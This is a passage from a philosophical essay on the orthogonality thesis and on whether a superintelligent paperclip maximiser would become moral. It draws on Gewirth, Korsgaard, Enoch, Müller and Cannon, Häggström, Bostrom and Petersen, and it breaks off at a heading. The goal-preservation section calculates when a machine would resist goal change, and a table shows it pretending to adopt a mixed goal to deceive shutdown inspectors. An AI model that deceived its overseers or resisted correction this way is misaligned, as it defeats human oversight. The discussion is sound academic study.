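Suppose the maximiser does sincerely claim a right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains why Gewirth thinks the maximiser must then grant the same right to others. An agent claims the right because she is an agent with purposes she wants to achieve. If that reason justifies her claim, it justifies the same claim by every other agent. Similarly, if I say that I may vote because I am over eighteen, I must accept that you may vote if you are over eighteen too.

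One objection is that this argument gives an agent no reason to respect the rights that others claim. The agent claimed a right because it needed freedom for its own purposes, so it only has to accept that every other agent has a similar reason to claim a right for itself. Two bidders at an auction can each admit that the other has just as good a reason to want the painting, and both can keep bidding. The maximiser could likewise admit that people have good reason to claim rights against it, and still ignore their claims.

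Gewirth can reply that the agent claimed others *ought* not to interfere, rather than merely wishing they wouldn't, and that if other agents can make the same claim against it on the same grounds, it ought to comply. This reply works if the agent's need gives others a reason to leave it alone. But so far Gewirth has argued only that the agent has a reason to want to be left alone, so the reply has the same weakness as the step from need to right.

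The maximiser could also claim a right to freedom for a narrower reason, that it is an agent *that makes paperclips*. Gewirth insisted that being an agent must itself be a sufficient reason, and in the human case he seems to be right. We wouldn't believe a pianist who said that she had a right to freedom only because she played the piano, since she would presumably still object to slavery if she stopped playing. The maximiser could make the same kind of claim sincerely, because it would now want to be melted down for paperclips if it ever stopped making them.

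### Kornai's proposed theorem

Kornai wanted to turn Gewirth's argument into a formally verified proof and use it to limit what artificial general intelligence might do. He defined artificial general intelligence as artificial agents at least as capable as humans of voluntary action and of reasoning about its consequences. His safety target was no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations, which he reached by comparing the risk from an extremely fast computer with the risk of a natural mass extinction. He thought no physical restraint could be that reliable, because physicists' best measurements are accurate to only about one part in 10¹². He therefore looked to mathematics instead.

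Kornai hoped to bind machines to ethical principles "the same way" that everyone is bound by the impossibility of squaring the circle with a ruler and compass, however clever they are and whatever they want. He wrote that if Gewirth's argument turned out to be free of errors, it would "trump" the orthogonality thesis for any machine that could understand it. Armstrong cited Kornai's paper as evidence that the view he was arguing against had real supporters.

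The philosopher E. J. Bond objected that Gewirth reduced moral evil to logical error. Kornai replied that this was the whole point, because if wickedness is a kind of incompetence, more competent machines can restrain less competent ones.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded Gewirth's argument in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. One difficulty was that "I" refers to whichever agent is going through the argument. To handle this, they used David Kaplan's logic for words such as "I" and "now", in which a sentence is valid if it is true no matter who says it and when. "I am here now" is valid in this sense, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else. In the process, they found and fixed some minor problems in the argument. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal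 Reasoning* (2019) describes the same work and notes that the full derivation is publicly available in the Archive of Formal Proofs.

This is good evidence that a repaired version of the argument is valid (its conclusion follows from its premises). But the premises include an analysis of what purposes, obligations and rights are, and a proof checker can't test whether that analysis is correct. Someone who denies that needing freedom gives an agent a right to it can reject a premise. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that they don't aim to defend Gewirth's theory or compare it with others.

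Even a sound proof that every agent is committed to morality would not prevent a machine from killing people. If Gewirth is right, a machine that did so would contradict itself, but it could still act on inconsistent reasons. Geometry differs in that a machine can't square the circle, whether or not it knows this, because no such construction exists.

Kornai recognised part of this problem. He pointed out that people live with contradictions all the time, and quoted the philosopher Robert Nozick's remark that someone willing to bear the label "irrational" can "skip away happily". A contradiction could do more damage to a machine that reasoned by classical logic, in which anything follows from a contradiction. Such a machine might prove that bridges don't need supports, and its factories would soon have problems. But Kornai noted that engineers can already design systems that don't crash when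 their data is inconsistent. The maximiser could also become consistent more easily by no longer claiming that it has any rights.

To deal with machines that reject rationality, Kornai hoped for a further theorem showing that no system of reasoning could outperform another in general unless it could also prove Gewirth's principle. Machines that rejected the principle would then be at a disadvantage, and machines that accepted it could keep them under control. Such a theorem would connect intelligence with morality in the way that the orthogonality thesis denies. But Kornai called his remarks speculative and didn't prove the theorem. Even a machine that could prove the principle might still not follow it.

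Kornai also warned that a machine might accept the principle without recognising people as agents. Few people have qualms about poisoning termites, and a superintelligence might think of us in much the same way. He suggested three remedies. People could treat one another better, so that a higher intelligence had more reason to respect them. Engineers could build the ability to recognise agents so deeply into a machine that the machine wouldn't want to lose it. Or someone might prove that every agent ought to equip itself with this ability. The second remedy may well be the most practical, but people's safety would then depend on good design as well as on the machine's reasoning.

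If all of this worked, the machine would leave people alive and free, but it wouldn't necessarily help them flourish. Kornai compared the principle to the medical rule "first, do no harm". This is less than benevolence, but it would be enough to stop the paperclip maximiser.

### Korsgaard's regress

Korsgaard's argument for Kant's humanity formula starts from what an agent values rather than from what it needs. Kahn (2023), in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

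1. Rational agents necessarily see their ends as objectively good.
2. Nothing is objectively good independently of rational beings.
3. Rational agents must therefore see their own capacity for rational choice as unconditionally good.
4. If they see it as unconditionally good in themselves, they must treat it as an end in everyone who has it.

Kahn illustrates this with a piece of chocolate. If I decide to eat it, I must think that eating it is good. It isn't good in all circumstances, so something must make it good now. Part of the answer is that I want it, but wanting it isn't enough, since a person with gout may want red meat that will make him ill. The chocolate must also contribute to my happiness. Korsgaard follows Kant in thinking that even happiness is good only if I deserve it, and that I deserve it only if I have a good will. A good will needs nothing else to make it good, so the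 regress stops there. Korsgaard regards a good will as the capacity for rational choice in its perfected form, and concludes that I must value this capacity unconditionally.

That last step is questionable, because something can be valuable once it's complete without being valuable before then. A half-built bridge, for example, is useless until it reaches the other bank. Someone might value good choices unconditionally but think the capacity to choose is worth only as much as the choices it leads to.

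The paperclip maximiser can reject the argument at a much earlier step, by denying that it sees paperclips as *good*. Korsgaard argues that when we act, we take reason to be guiding us, and so we suppose that our end is good. But the maximiser might suppose only that it has found an effective way to get more paperclips. Some philosophers deny that even human beings always see their ends as good.

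If the maximiser does think that paperclips are good, it can say that they are good in themselves, which ends the regress before it reaches rational choice. Korsgaard would ask how it knows. She thinks we have no insight into a realm of intrinsic values and can be sure only that some things are good or bad for us. As Kahn puts it, there are "no Geiger counters for goodness". This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims to have discovered that paperclips are intrinsically valuable, but the maximiser can pursue them without making that claim.

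The maximiser also doesn't think that its wanting paperclips is what makes them worth having. If I like chocolate, I might happily take a pill that made me like toffee just as much instead. The maximiser would refuse a pill that made it want staples, because there would then be fewer paperclips. It still values itself only as a means of making them, and nothing in the regress forces it to value itself as an end.

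#### Valuing reason in others

Suppose a paperclip maximiser values its own rational nature for its own sake. Korsgaard thinks consistency then requires it to value rational nature in everyone. The maximiser might reply that it values rational nature only in paperclip makers.

Kahn considers a similar reply to Korsgaard's later argument that we have duties to animals. Korsgaard says we value our own animal nature, for instance when we care about not suffering, and so we must value it in other animals too. Critics answer that we might value it only as the animal nature of a rational being. Korsgaard responds that we have no positive reason to think our valuing is restricted in this way. She also asks us to imagine that we are about to lose our rationality and can decide whether somebody will torture us afterwards. She thinks anyone who says the torture wouldn't matter is lying or deceiving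 themselves.

Kahn disagrees. He asks his students whether they should be afraid if someone is going to wipe their brains clean and then torture them, and only a handful say yes. His students may not be typical, and losing one's memories isn't the same as losing one's reason, as he admits. But their answers are some evidence that a person could sincerely value their animal nature only under a restriction.

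We can ask the maximiser a version of Korsgaard's question. Suppose it is about to lose all interest in paperclips but will remain as intelligent as ever, and we ask what should happen to it afterwards. It would ask us to turn it into paperclips. We have no reason to doubt its sincerity, and its answer is positive evidence that it doesn't value rational nature as such.

In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard extends the argument by saying that things are good or bad only because they are good or bad *for* creatures, including creatures that can feel but can't reason. A machine that accepted this would have to respect animals as well as people. But if the machine had no feelings, perhaps nothing could be good or bad for it in this sense, and the argument would have no starting point.

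### Morality as a standard of action

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard makes the more ambitious claim that the moral law is constitutive of agency. *The End of Agency and the Origin of Morality* (2025), a master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh, explains this with her example of a house. A house's function is to provide shelter, so anyone building one must at least try to give it sealed walls and a roof. Someone who doesn't try to do anything of the kind isn't building a house, so the builder needs no separate justification for these standards.

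Korsgaard thinks that action has standards of this kind too. To act, an agent must try to be effective, which commits it to taking the means to its ends. Its movements must also come from the agent as a whole, not from some force inside it. Human beings have conflicting impulses, so they need a principle for deciding which ones to act on, and she argues that this principle is the categorical imperative. A person who acts immorally acts defectively and is "less of an agent". Human beings cannot avoid these standards by giving up action, because they are "condemned to choice and action", and even standing still is a choice.

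The maximiser seems to have all the unity that Korsgaard requires of an agent. Its parts work together towards one goal, and it never has to choose between paperclips and anything else. Korsgaard could answer that the goal is a force at work inside the machine, so the machine isn't really acting. But then her argument doesn't apply to it, and it could still turn people into paperclips without being an agent in her sense.

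The dissertation objects that Korsgaard gives us no reason to value agency except as a means to things worth choosing. Korsgaard answers that constituting oneself as an agent is an activity, so there is no empty self that needs a reason before it can begin. The dissertation replies that a sceptic can still ask for a reason to engage in the activity. The maximiser has one, since being an effective planner gets it more paperclips. But this is a reason to meet the standards of effective planning, and the maximiser would need a further reason to meet moral standards.

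### The shmagent

Enoch (2006) argued in *Agency, shmagency* that such standards would lack authority even if Korsgaard were right about what agency involves. He imagined a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the aims constitutive of agency. When Korsgaard tells it that it isn't really acting, it replies that it is "perfectly happy performing shmactions". The rules of chess bind people only if they have a reason to play chess. Enoch thinks the standards of agency likewise bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and that this reason can't come from agency itself.

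Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replied that a person can stop playing chess and ask whether to start again, but can't step outside agency in the same way, because asking is itself something that agents do, as is every other activity they might take up instead. A shmagent that asks for a reason to be an agent is already engaged in giving and asking for reasons, so it is an agent. People can leave agency for a while, for instance by taking a sleeping pill, but they use their agency to do it.

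In *The Shmagency Question* (2015), Matthew Silverstein defends the view that agency is the source of moral standards, but he doesn't think this makes agency inescapable. He says that if we can use our agency to stop being agents, we have a way to escape it.

Enoch also suggested that someone who couldn't escape agency might take part in it "half-heartedly, indeed under protest". Ferrero answered that this makes sense for chess but not for agency. Someone who moves the pieces at gunpoint may only be pretending to play, but someone who pretends to act is still acting.

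According to *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, Korsgaard's side doesn't have to show that there is a reason to be an agent, because the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if they had no reason to be agents. This may be enough for human ethics, since people are already agents. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence, because nobody knows whether one would have to be an agent of the relevant kind.

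Ferrero grants that beings with no concern for the standards of agency can exist. He says only that they can't raise a philosophical challenge, and that if one of them uttered Enoch's speech, it would be like a parrot reciting a mantra. That may be a good answer to a sceptic, but a machine can be dangerous without raising such a challenge. Leffler (2019), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, agrees that becoming a shmagent would be self-defeating for an agent, but points out that some shmagents might already be outside agency. A machine could be outside it from the start.

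Ferrero also says we have no reason to expect a being indifferent to the standards of agency to behave much like an agent, except by a strange coincidence. If he were right, a superintelligence that planned well for years would almost certainly be a genuine agent. But the resemblance wouldn't be a coincidence if engineers had built the machine to plan well.

These arguments also depend on how much agency involves. Ferrero describes agency as the capacity to respond to reasons and to ask for and give them. The maximiser does this in an undemanding sense whenever it asks which factory would make more paperclips and explains its choice to a supplier. It can't easily escape agency in that sense, but nobody has shown that such agency brings moral standards with it. If agency involves following Korsgaard's moral law, the maximiser may never have been an agent. Ferrero defends only the claim that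 agency is inescapable and leaves aside whether anyone can derive moral rules from it.

Even if moral requirements could be derived from agency, an immoral machine might still be very capable. Korsgaard has to allow that a defective agent is still an agent, just as a house with a leaking roof is still a house, because otherwise nobody could ever do wrong. To conclude that a superintelligence would behave well, she would have to show that immorality made it worse at planning. Conflicting desires make some people bad planners, but the paperclip maximiser would not have this problem because it has only one desire.

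## Whether a superintelligence would revise its final goals

Gewirth and Korsgaard tried to show that agents are committed to morality regardless of what they want. A simpler hope is that a superintelligence would think about its goals and change them if they were terrible, as people sometimes do. Müller and Cannon think that those who give the usual warnings about superintelligence overlook this possibility because they use the word "intelligence" in two senses.

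### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

They reduce the case for existential risk (here, the risk that AI will wipe out humanity) to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Premise 1 must refer to general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, because a machine that escaped human control would have to understand a great deal about the world. Premise 2 must refer to instrumental intelligence, because a machine with general intelligence could ask whether its goal was good. The conclusion then doesn't follow, just as "banks lend money" and "rivers have banks" don't imply that part of a river lends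 money.

If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout, a defender of premise 2 has to explain why a machine with a terrible goal would keep it. Müller and Cannon consider four explanations: the machine can't reflect on its goals, it can but never does, it reflects on them but never revises them, or it revises them but doesn't act on the new ones. They find all four implausible, since people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

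If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout, the problem is with premise 1. DeepMind's program AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than people do, but it threatens nobody because it has no information about anything beyond the board. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous because it realizes that more computing power and a secure supply of electricity would help it play better. It might then conclude that killing everyone is the safest way to win. This computer reasons about more than the moves in a game. An adult playing a small child can also think beyond the board, and may decide to lose so that the child has fun. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could see the relevance of power stations to chess would never ask whether chess matters.

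They compare the two kinds of intelligence with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to follow his orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war. But this comparison supports their opponents' view. The general gives up the battle because she wants to win the war, and that goal stays the same throughout. She could be brilliant at pursuing it without ever asking whether her side deserves to win.

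Their Go example has the same weakness. They imagine a superhuman Go player that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", and they say the line between such thoughts seems arbitrary. But there is a good reason for the line, because only the first thought helps the machine win.

The machine could probably have the second thought anyway. Cannon posted the paper for discussion on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* There, Cannon or a co-author said they took the orthogonality thesis to mean that a machine cannot even consider whether a world full of pleasure is better than a world full of pain. A commenter answered that agents can consider whatever they like without being moved by it. The commenter was right, because Bostrom's thesis doesn't limit what a machine can think about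 or what it can believe about ethics.

Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental machine could still do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly. This is a large concession, because if a machine could outwit everyone who tried to stop it, it would make little difference to its victims whether it also had general intelligence.

### Whether ignoring good reasons is unintelligent

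*Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023) makes the related claim that the word "intelligent" doesn't really apply to a machine that fails to do what there is good reason to do, however efficiently it achieves its ends.

Wright and Sparks start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks it is a mistake to build machines that pursue fixed objectives. He gives the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Russell would rather build machines that pursue *our* objectives but are uncertain what these are, so that they have a reason to ask us and to let us switch them off. Wright and Sparks consider this an improvement but point out that people can want bad things. They would like machines to judge for themselves which ends are good. They don't claim that a machine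 needs autonomy in Kant's sense to do this, and they think machines may never have it.

This is worth considering as advice to engineers, though a machine that overrode people's wishes because of its own bad judgement could be worse than one that simply obeyed. But if it is meant as a claim about which machines are possible, it changes only what we call them. *Architectural Wisdom* instead describes a machine that never asks whether its goal is worth pursuing as lacking wisdom but no less intelligent, though it admits that the boundary between wisdom and intelligence isn't sharp. Whichever word we use, we still need to know whether a machine that plans superbly would keep pursuing a terrible goal.

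### The standard for judging a goal

Häggström considered each of Müller and Cannon's four explanations. He rejected the idea that a superintelligence might be unable to think about its goals, because by definition it would outdo people at almost every kind of thinking. He also rejected the idea that it might revise its goals but not act on them, because an AI's goals are just whatever it acts to achieve. He left open how often it would reflect on its final goal. People seem to do this more than other animals, so a superintelligence might do it more than people, but he called this wild extrapolation and said the answer may depend on the machine's design.

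His main argument is that reflection would rarely change a superintelligence's final goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. While it is wondering, it still has its old goal, so it judges "better" by the number of paperclips. It therefore asks which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer will usually be the one it already has.

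Dung makes much the same point by separating abilities from motives. He grants that a superintelligence would probably be able to reconsider its goals, and that it might be better than anyone at working out what it morally ought to do. But being able to do something doesn't give an agent a motive to do it, just as a bank clerk may know how to rob the bank and never be tempted. To answer Dung, Müller and Cannon would have to name something the machine already cares about that would lead it to change its goals, or show that a moral belief can motivate an agent by itself.

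Häggström also answers Müller and Cannon's complaint that the machine can't think certain thoughts. He distinguishes the ability to consider a claim from the ability to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes it *harder* to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. One thought on Müller and Cannon's list is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, this is false too, so an intelligent Go player wouldn't believe it. That reply is inadequate, because people who object to killing all humans aren't worried about games of Go. But Häggström can instead take the phrase to mean a loss of pleasure or a gain in suffering. The machine could then agree that the killing has negative utility and ask why it should care.

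The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't set aside its interest in paperclips and see that ecosystems mattered more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been to make paperclips until something worthier came along, not simply to maximise them. But if we redescribe every change of goal as the discovery of an older one, goal preservation becomes true by definition and no longer helps us predict what a machine will do. Häggström admits that there is circularity in his case, and it is plainest in this answer.

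### Goal preservation in numbers

Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. This applies only to final goals, since an agent will drop an instrumental goal that stops being useful. For software, which can copy itself, Bostrom considers goal preservation even more fundamental than survival.

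Suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to make 1,000,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal and only 1,000 if it adopts a moral one. It may fully understand that the second goal is morally better, but it compares the two by counting paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has.

Now suppose inspectors will shut the machine down with 90% probability unless it adopts a mixed goal that gives weight to both human welfare and paperclips. With the mixed goal, it would make 300,000 paperclips. If it keeps its old goal, it has a 10% chance of making 1,000,000, for an expected total of 100,000. It therefore changes its goal, and it would do so whenever the chance of a shutdown was above 70%.

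| What the machine does | Chance that it keeps running | Paperclips if it does | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its goal, with no inspectors | 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Adopts a moral goal, with no inspectors | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Openly keeps its goal, with inspectors | 10% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Adopts the mixed goal, with inspectors | 100% | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Pretends to adopt the mixed goal, with a 40% chance that the inspectors notice and shut it down | 60% | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |

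In every case, the machine does whatever leads to the most paperclips. This usually means keeping its goal, but not always. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, likewise rejects the idea that a rational agent will never choose an action that changes its goal. She also doubts that an AI would always act to maximise a utility function. If she is right, calculations like these are only a rough guide.

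The last row shows that the machine would prefer to deceive the inspectors if it could. A real change is worth more than a pretence only if the inspectors would catch the pretence more than 70% of the time. But a real change would outlast the inspection. Once the machine cares about human welfare, it has a reason not to go back to its old goal, because people would suffer if it did.

### When an agent has reason to change

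Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent may deliberately change its own final goals:

- Other agents can see its goals and judge it by them. For example, it might come to value keeping its agreements for their own sake, so that others will trade with it.
- Others care what its goals are, and it wants to please or frustrate them.
- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion motivates.
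- Part of its goal takes up a lot of memory and will hardly ever affect a decision, so it deletes that part.

Of these situations, only having a goal about its own goals would lead an agent to become moral because it thought it should, and it would already have to want to be moral. In the others, the agent would change its goals because of what it could gain or save.

Häggström imagines a more extreme case. A stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser obeys, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximiser obeys because that leads to more paperclips. Häggström notes that the threat seems not to work on a machine that uses functional decision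 theory, a controversial theory designed partly to let agents resist blackmail. A machine that does give in does so without considering the merits of ecosystems, and an AI that wanted staples could have made the same threat.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström describe cases in which an AGI would change its own final goals in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. In their opening story, a paperclip maximiser of roughly human intelligence realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would know that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. It therefore changes its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. Later it extends this goal to include the desires of the rest of humanity, and it rewrites its code so that people can check what it wants.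 It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

Most changes of this kind require three conditions. The machine must expect the change to advance its old goal, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goal at least partly. According to Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, the second condition fails for a machine far more powerful than anyone else, because it needn't worry about how others treat it, and the orthogonality thesis then applies in full. A superintelligence that had already escaped human control would therefore have the least reason to change its goal for our sake.

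Even a machine that needed to worry about others might not become kinder. Suppose two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing if they disagree. If one would rather get nothing than accept less than $80, and the other can see this, the first will probably get $80. A machine might therefore make itself greedy. It might also make itself vengeful so that its enemies would believe its threats.

A series of sensible changes can also end badly by the standard of the original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance and, to build trust, both adopt the goal of making paperclips and thumbtacks. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, threatens them with war unless they adopt *its* goal. They agree because, by their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks they can make in peace are worth more than the paperclips they will lose. The former paperclip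 maximiser now hates paperclips, although it had a good reason for each change. It could have prevented this by including in its first change a rule against any later change that would mean fewer paperclips. But an ally might not trust a partner still so loyal to its old goal.

In the most competitive environments, the three authors expect almost any goal to gradually disappear. If many equally advanced AIs are fighting for scarce resources, an AI that cares slightly more about paperclips and slightly less about influencing its rivals will die. The survivors might converge on nearly the same goals, but these would be whatever goals help an AI survive, which might not include being good to humans.

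These counterexamples apply to the strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which covers every environment, but not to the weak one. The published version, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (2020), accordingly names the "Strong Orthogonality Thesis" in its full title. A more intelligent machine will often be better at seeing when changing its goals would be to its advantage. Its intelligence therefore does affect its goals, but the machine changes them to strike bargains or avoid danger rather than because of moral insight.

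### People who change their ends

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people revise their goals. Bostrom thinks our goals often drift because we don't know exactly what they are. Someone might spend years training as a lawyer and then realise that they only ever wanted their father's approval. This person has learned about their goals without necessarily changing them.

In other cases, a person's final goals do change. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake later. Bostrom explains this by other final goals the person already has. They may want to become someone who cares deeply about another person, or to experience being a parent, which includes loving the child. Both explanations are plausible and fit his account, since the change serves something the person wants now. Most parents would refuse a drug that made them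 stop loving their children, even if they knew they would feel no regret afterwards. Goal preservation seems to apply to people too, at least for the goals they are sure of.

Häggström goes further and suggests that human flexibility is a kind of confusion, in which people can't see clearly what they want, so they try one aim after another and are easily influenced. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, knows what it wants and isn't distracted. His nearest human comparison is a heroin addict who robs his old mother to pay for the next dose. But many addicts wish they didn't want the drug, and they can act on that wish by going to a clinic. It would be odd to call this desire about their own desires a confusion, and the paperclip maximiser has no such desire.

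Dung offers two answers to the human evidence. The first is that people's final goals may be basic drives for things like food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This isn't very convincing, because it would make love and justice mere means to staying alive, and people have died for both. The second is that humans and AI systems are very different, so thinking might affect people's final goals without affecting a machine's. This answer is better, but whether it's true depends on how developers build the machine.

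Human evidence also gives limited support to the hope that reflection leads to goodness. A commenter on Cannon's post pointed out that intelligent people have pursued very different goals for years, from Hitler's extermination of people he thought inferior to Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. Another imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more intelligent. They might never change sides, because their loyalties come from history rather than from an argument. If so, reflection might leave people with different but stable goals.

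In his reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström describes a similar possibility that Armstrong suggested to him. A machine's goals may change until they reach a stable goal, one that the machine no longer revises. If the orthogonality thesis is true, almost any goal could be stable. If every superintelligence discovers and obeys an objective morality, there may be only one stable goal. There might also be a moderate number, and designers would then need to give the machine an initial goal close enough to a good one.

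### Vague and conflicting goals

An agent with several goals may find it harder to compare its options than a paperclip maximiser, which can use a single number. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that what helps an agent achieve one of its goals may not serve its goals taken together. The paper applies this to self-preservation, but it applies equally to goal preservation. If a machine wants both paperclips and clean rivers, keeping its desire for paperclips will lead to more paperclips and more pollution, so we can't tell whether it should keep that desire until we know how much it cares about each.

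If the machine values one clean river as much as 10,000 paperclips, it can go back to comparing numbers, and it will usually want to keep that rate of exchange. If it has no settled rate, its present goals don't determine what it should do, and it has to work out what it cares about. Müller and Cannon's argument is stronger in this second case, because thinking about its goals would be part of making a decision.

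What the machine decides will depend on what it cared about before. One commenter on Cannon's post described ethical reasoning as weighing some of our desires against others, and doubted that it could create a desire from nothing. If I told you that it was right to buy bananas and paint them purple, you would ask why, and I would eventually have to mention something you already found desirable. A machine that cared a little about people might come to care more as it resolved conflicts among its desires, but one that cared only about paperclips and staples could decide between them without considering people at all.

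### Petersen's route from vague goals to ethics

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that even the paperclip maximiser would have to work out what its goal meant, and that this might make it ethical. "Maximise paperclips" doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap if anyone used them. Most importantly, it leaves open whether something is still a paperclip if there is no paper left to clip and nobody to clip it. If it doesn't count, the machine is much less dangerous. Programmers couldn't settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn the details of its final goal.

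It is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal, a problem Petersen calls "Hume's dilemma". If a machine revises its goal for a reason, that reason seems to come from some deeper goal, which was its real final goal. If it revises its goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Yet people seem to learn final goals. Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value good company over money, and we think he has improved. We could say that he always wanted happiness and has found a better way to get it, but "happiness" is so vague that this explains very little.

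Petersen answers that an agent can fill in a vague goal by making its thoughts cohere. Coherence is a strong enough standard to guide reasoning, but too formal to be a goal itself. For instance, a machine whose goal both required and forbade paperclips under 20 nanometres would have to resolve the contradiction. Petersen thinks coherence also applies over time. The philosopher Sharon Street describes Hortense, who, like Parfit's man, is indifferent to future Tuesdays. She may have to hire thugs to drag her to surgery she has booked for a Tuesday. Petersen says she seems more like two agents at war than one, and that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves.

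For software, it's unclear who those future selves are, because the machine might copy itself, redesign itself or merge with other programs. Bostrom suggests that we might do better to identify such agents by their "teleological threads" (processes that share final goals) than by their bodies or memories. Petersen infers that a coherent machine will not treat a future self that carries out its goals as importantly different from a separate descendant that does so.

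Petersen then extends the argument from the machine's successors back to its designers. They passed their goals on to it, just as it will pass its goals on to its successors, so it can learn what it wants by learning what they wanted. They wanted paperclips for holding paper together, so it will aim for *useful* paperclips. Even if the designer was a mad scientist taking revenge on her old boss at an office-supply store, her goals are connected with other people's, and the machine will find no clear point at which to stop taking further people's goals into account. It will therefore try to make everyone's goals cohere, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

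The step backwards, which he says is his own addition to Bostrom's ideas, is the weakest. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to care what its successors want, because there will be fewer paperclips if they want something else. It has no similar reason to care what its predecessors wanted. If it wants as many paperclips as possible and learns that its designers wanted only useful ones, following their wishes will produce fewer paperclips.

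Petersen could reply that the machine hasn't yet settled what it wants, so it can't make that comparison. That seems fair where its goal is vague, and its designers' intentions would be a natural way to fill the gaps. But the machine could just as coherently choose the simplest definition of "paperclip", or the one that let it make the most paperclips. Engineers could build a machine that deferred to its designers' intentions, as Russell proposes, but it would defer because they built it to, rather than because it was intelligent.

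Taking account of other people's goals is also different from caring about them. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection to Korsgaard that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering in the world as possible could apparently be completely coherent. This is a problem for Petersen too, because such a Caligula would study everyone's goals carefully in order to frustrate them.

Petersen concedes that his argument doesn't cover a goal simple enough for programmers to specify in full. If they could define a paperclip by its exact alloy, shape and size, and a machine with that goal could become superintelligent, "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30%. Each of his claims is plausible, he explains, but it is much less likely that all of them are true. For example, if five independent claims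 each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. Petersen thinks even a 30% chance should significantly affect how much money people spend on AI safety rather than on other causes, such as saving people from starvation. He still recommends treading very carefully, since his estimate leaves a 70% chance that superintelligence won't automatically be ethical.

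## Whether knowing what is right moves an agent to do it

A paperclip maximiser will preserve its goal only as long as it judges every option by the number of paperclips. If a moral belief alone can move an agent to act, whatever else the agent wants, such a belief might lead the machine to spare people even though this would mean fewer paperclips.

### The Moral Realism Tall Order

Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, considered moral realism as one of four possible weaknesses in the standard theory of what a superintelligence would want. He found the criticisms "far from conclusive". In his 2021 reply to Müller and Cannon, he set out what would have to be true for realism to make a superintelligence behave well. The argument is roughly:

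1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them acts on them.
4. A superintelligence would therefore act morally.

Häggström calls the three premises together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He says that if they were all true, we would live in a "beautifully benign" world whose laws of nature guaranteed that any sufficiently clever arrangement of matter would try to do good.

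The argument needs the third premise because, without it, a machine that cares only about winning at Go could know that killing everyone was wrong and do it anyway.

Even if all three premises are true, people might not be safe. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. If this theory is the true morality, a superintelligence that obeyed it would turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from this arrangement, so the machine would replace us. If the theory is true but knowing it doesn't compel a machine to act, people could still design the machine to leave them a galaxy or two, so they would be better off if the third premise were false.

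### How much motivation the argument needs

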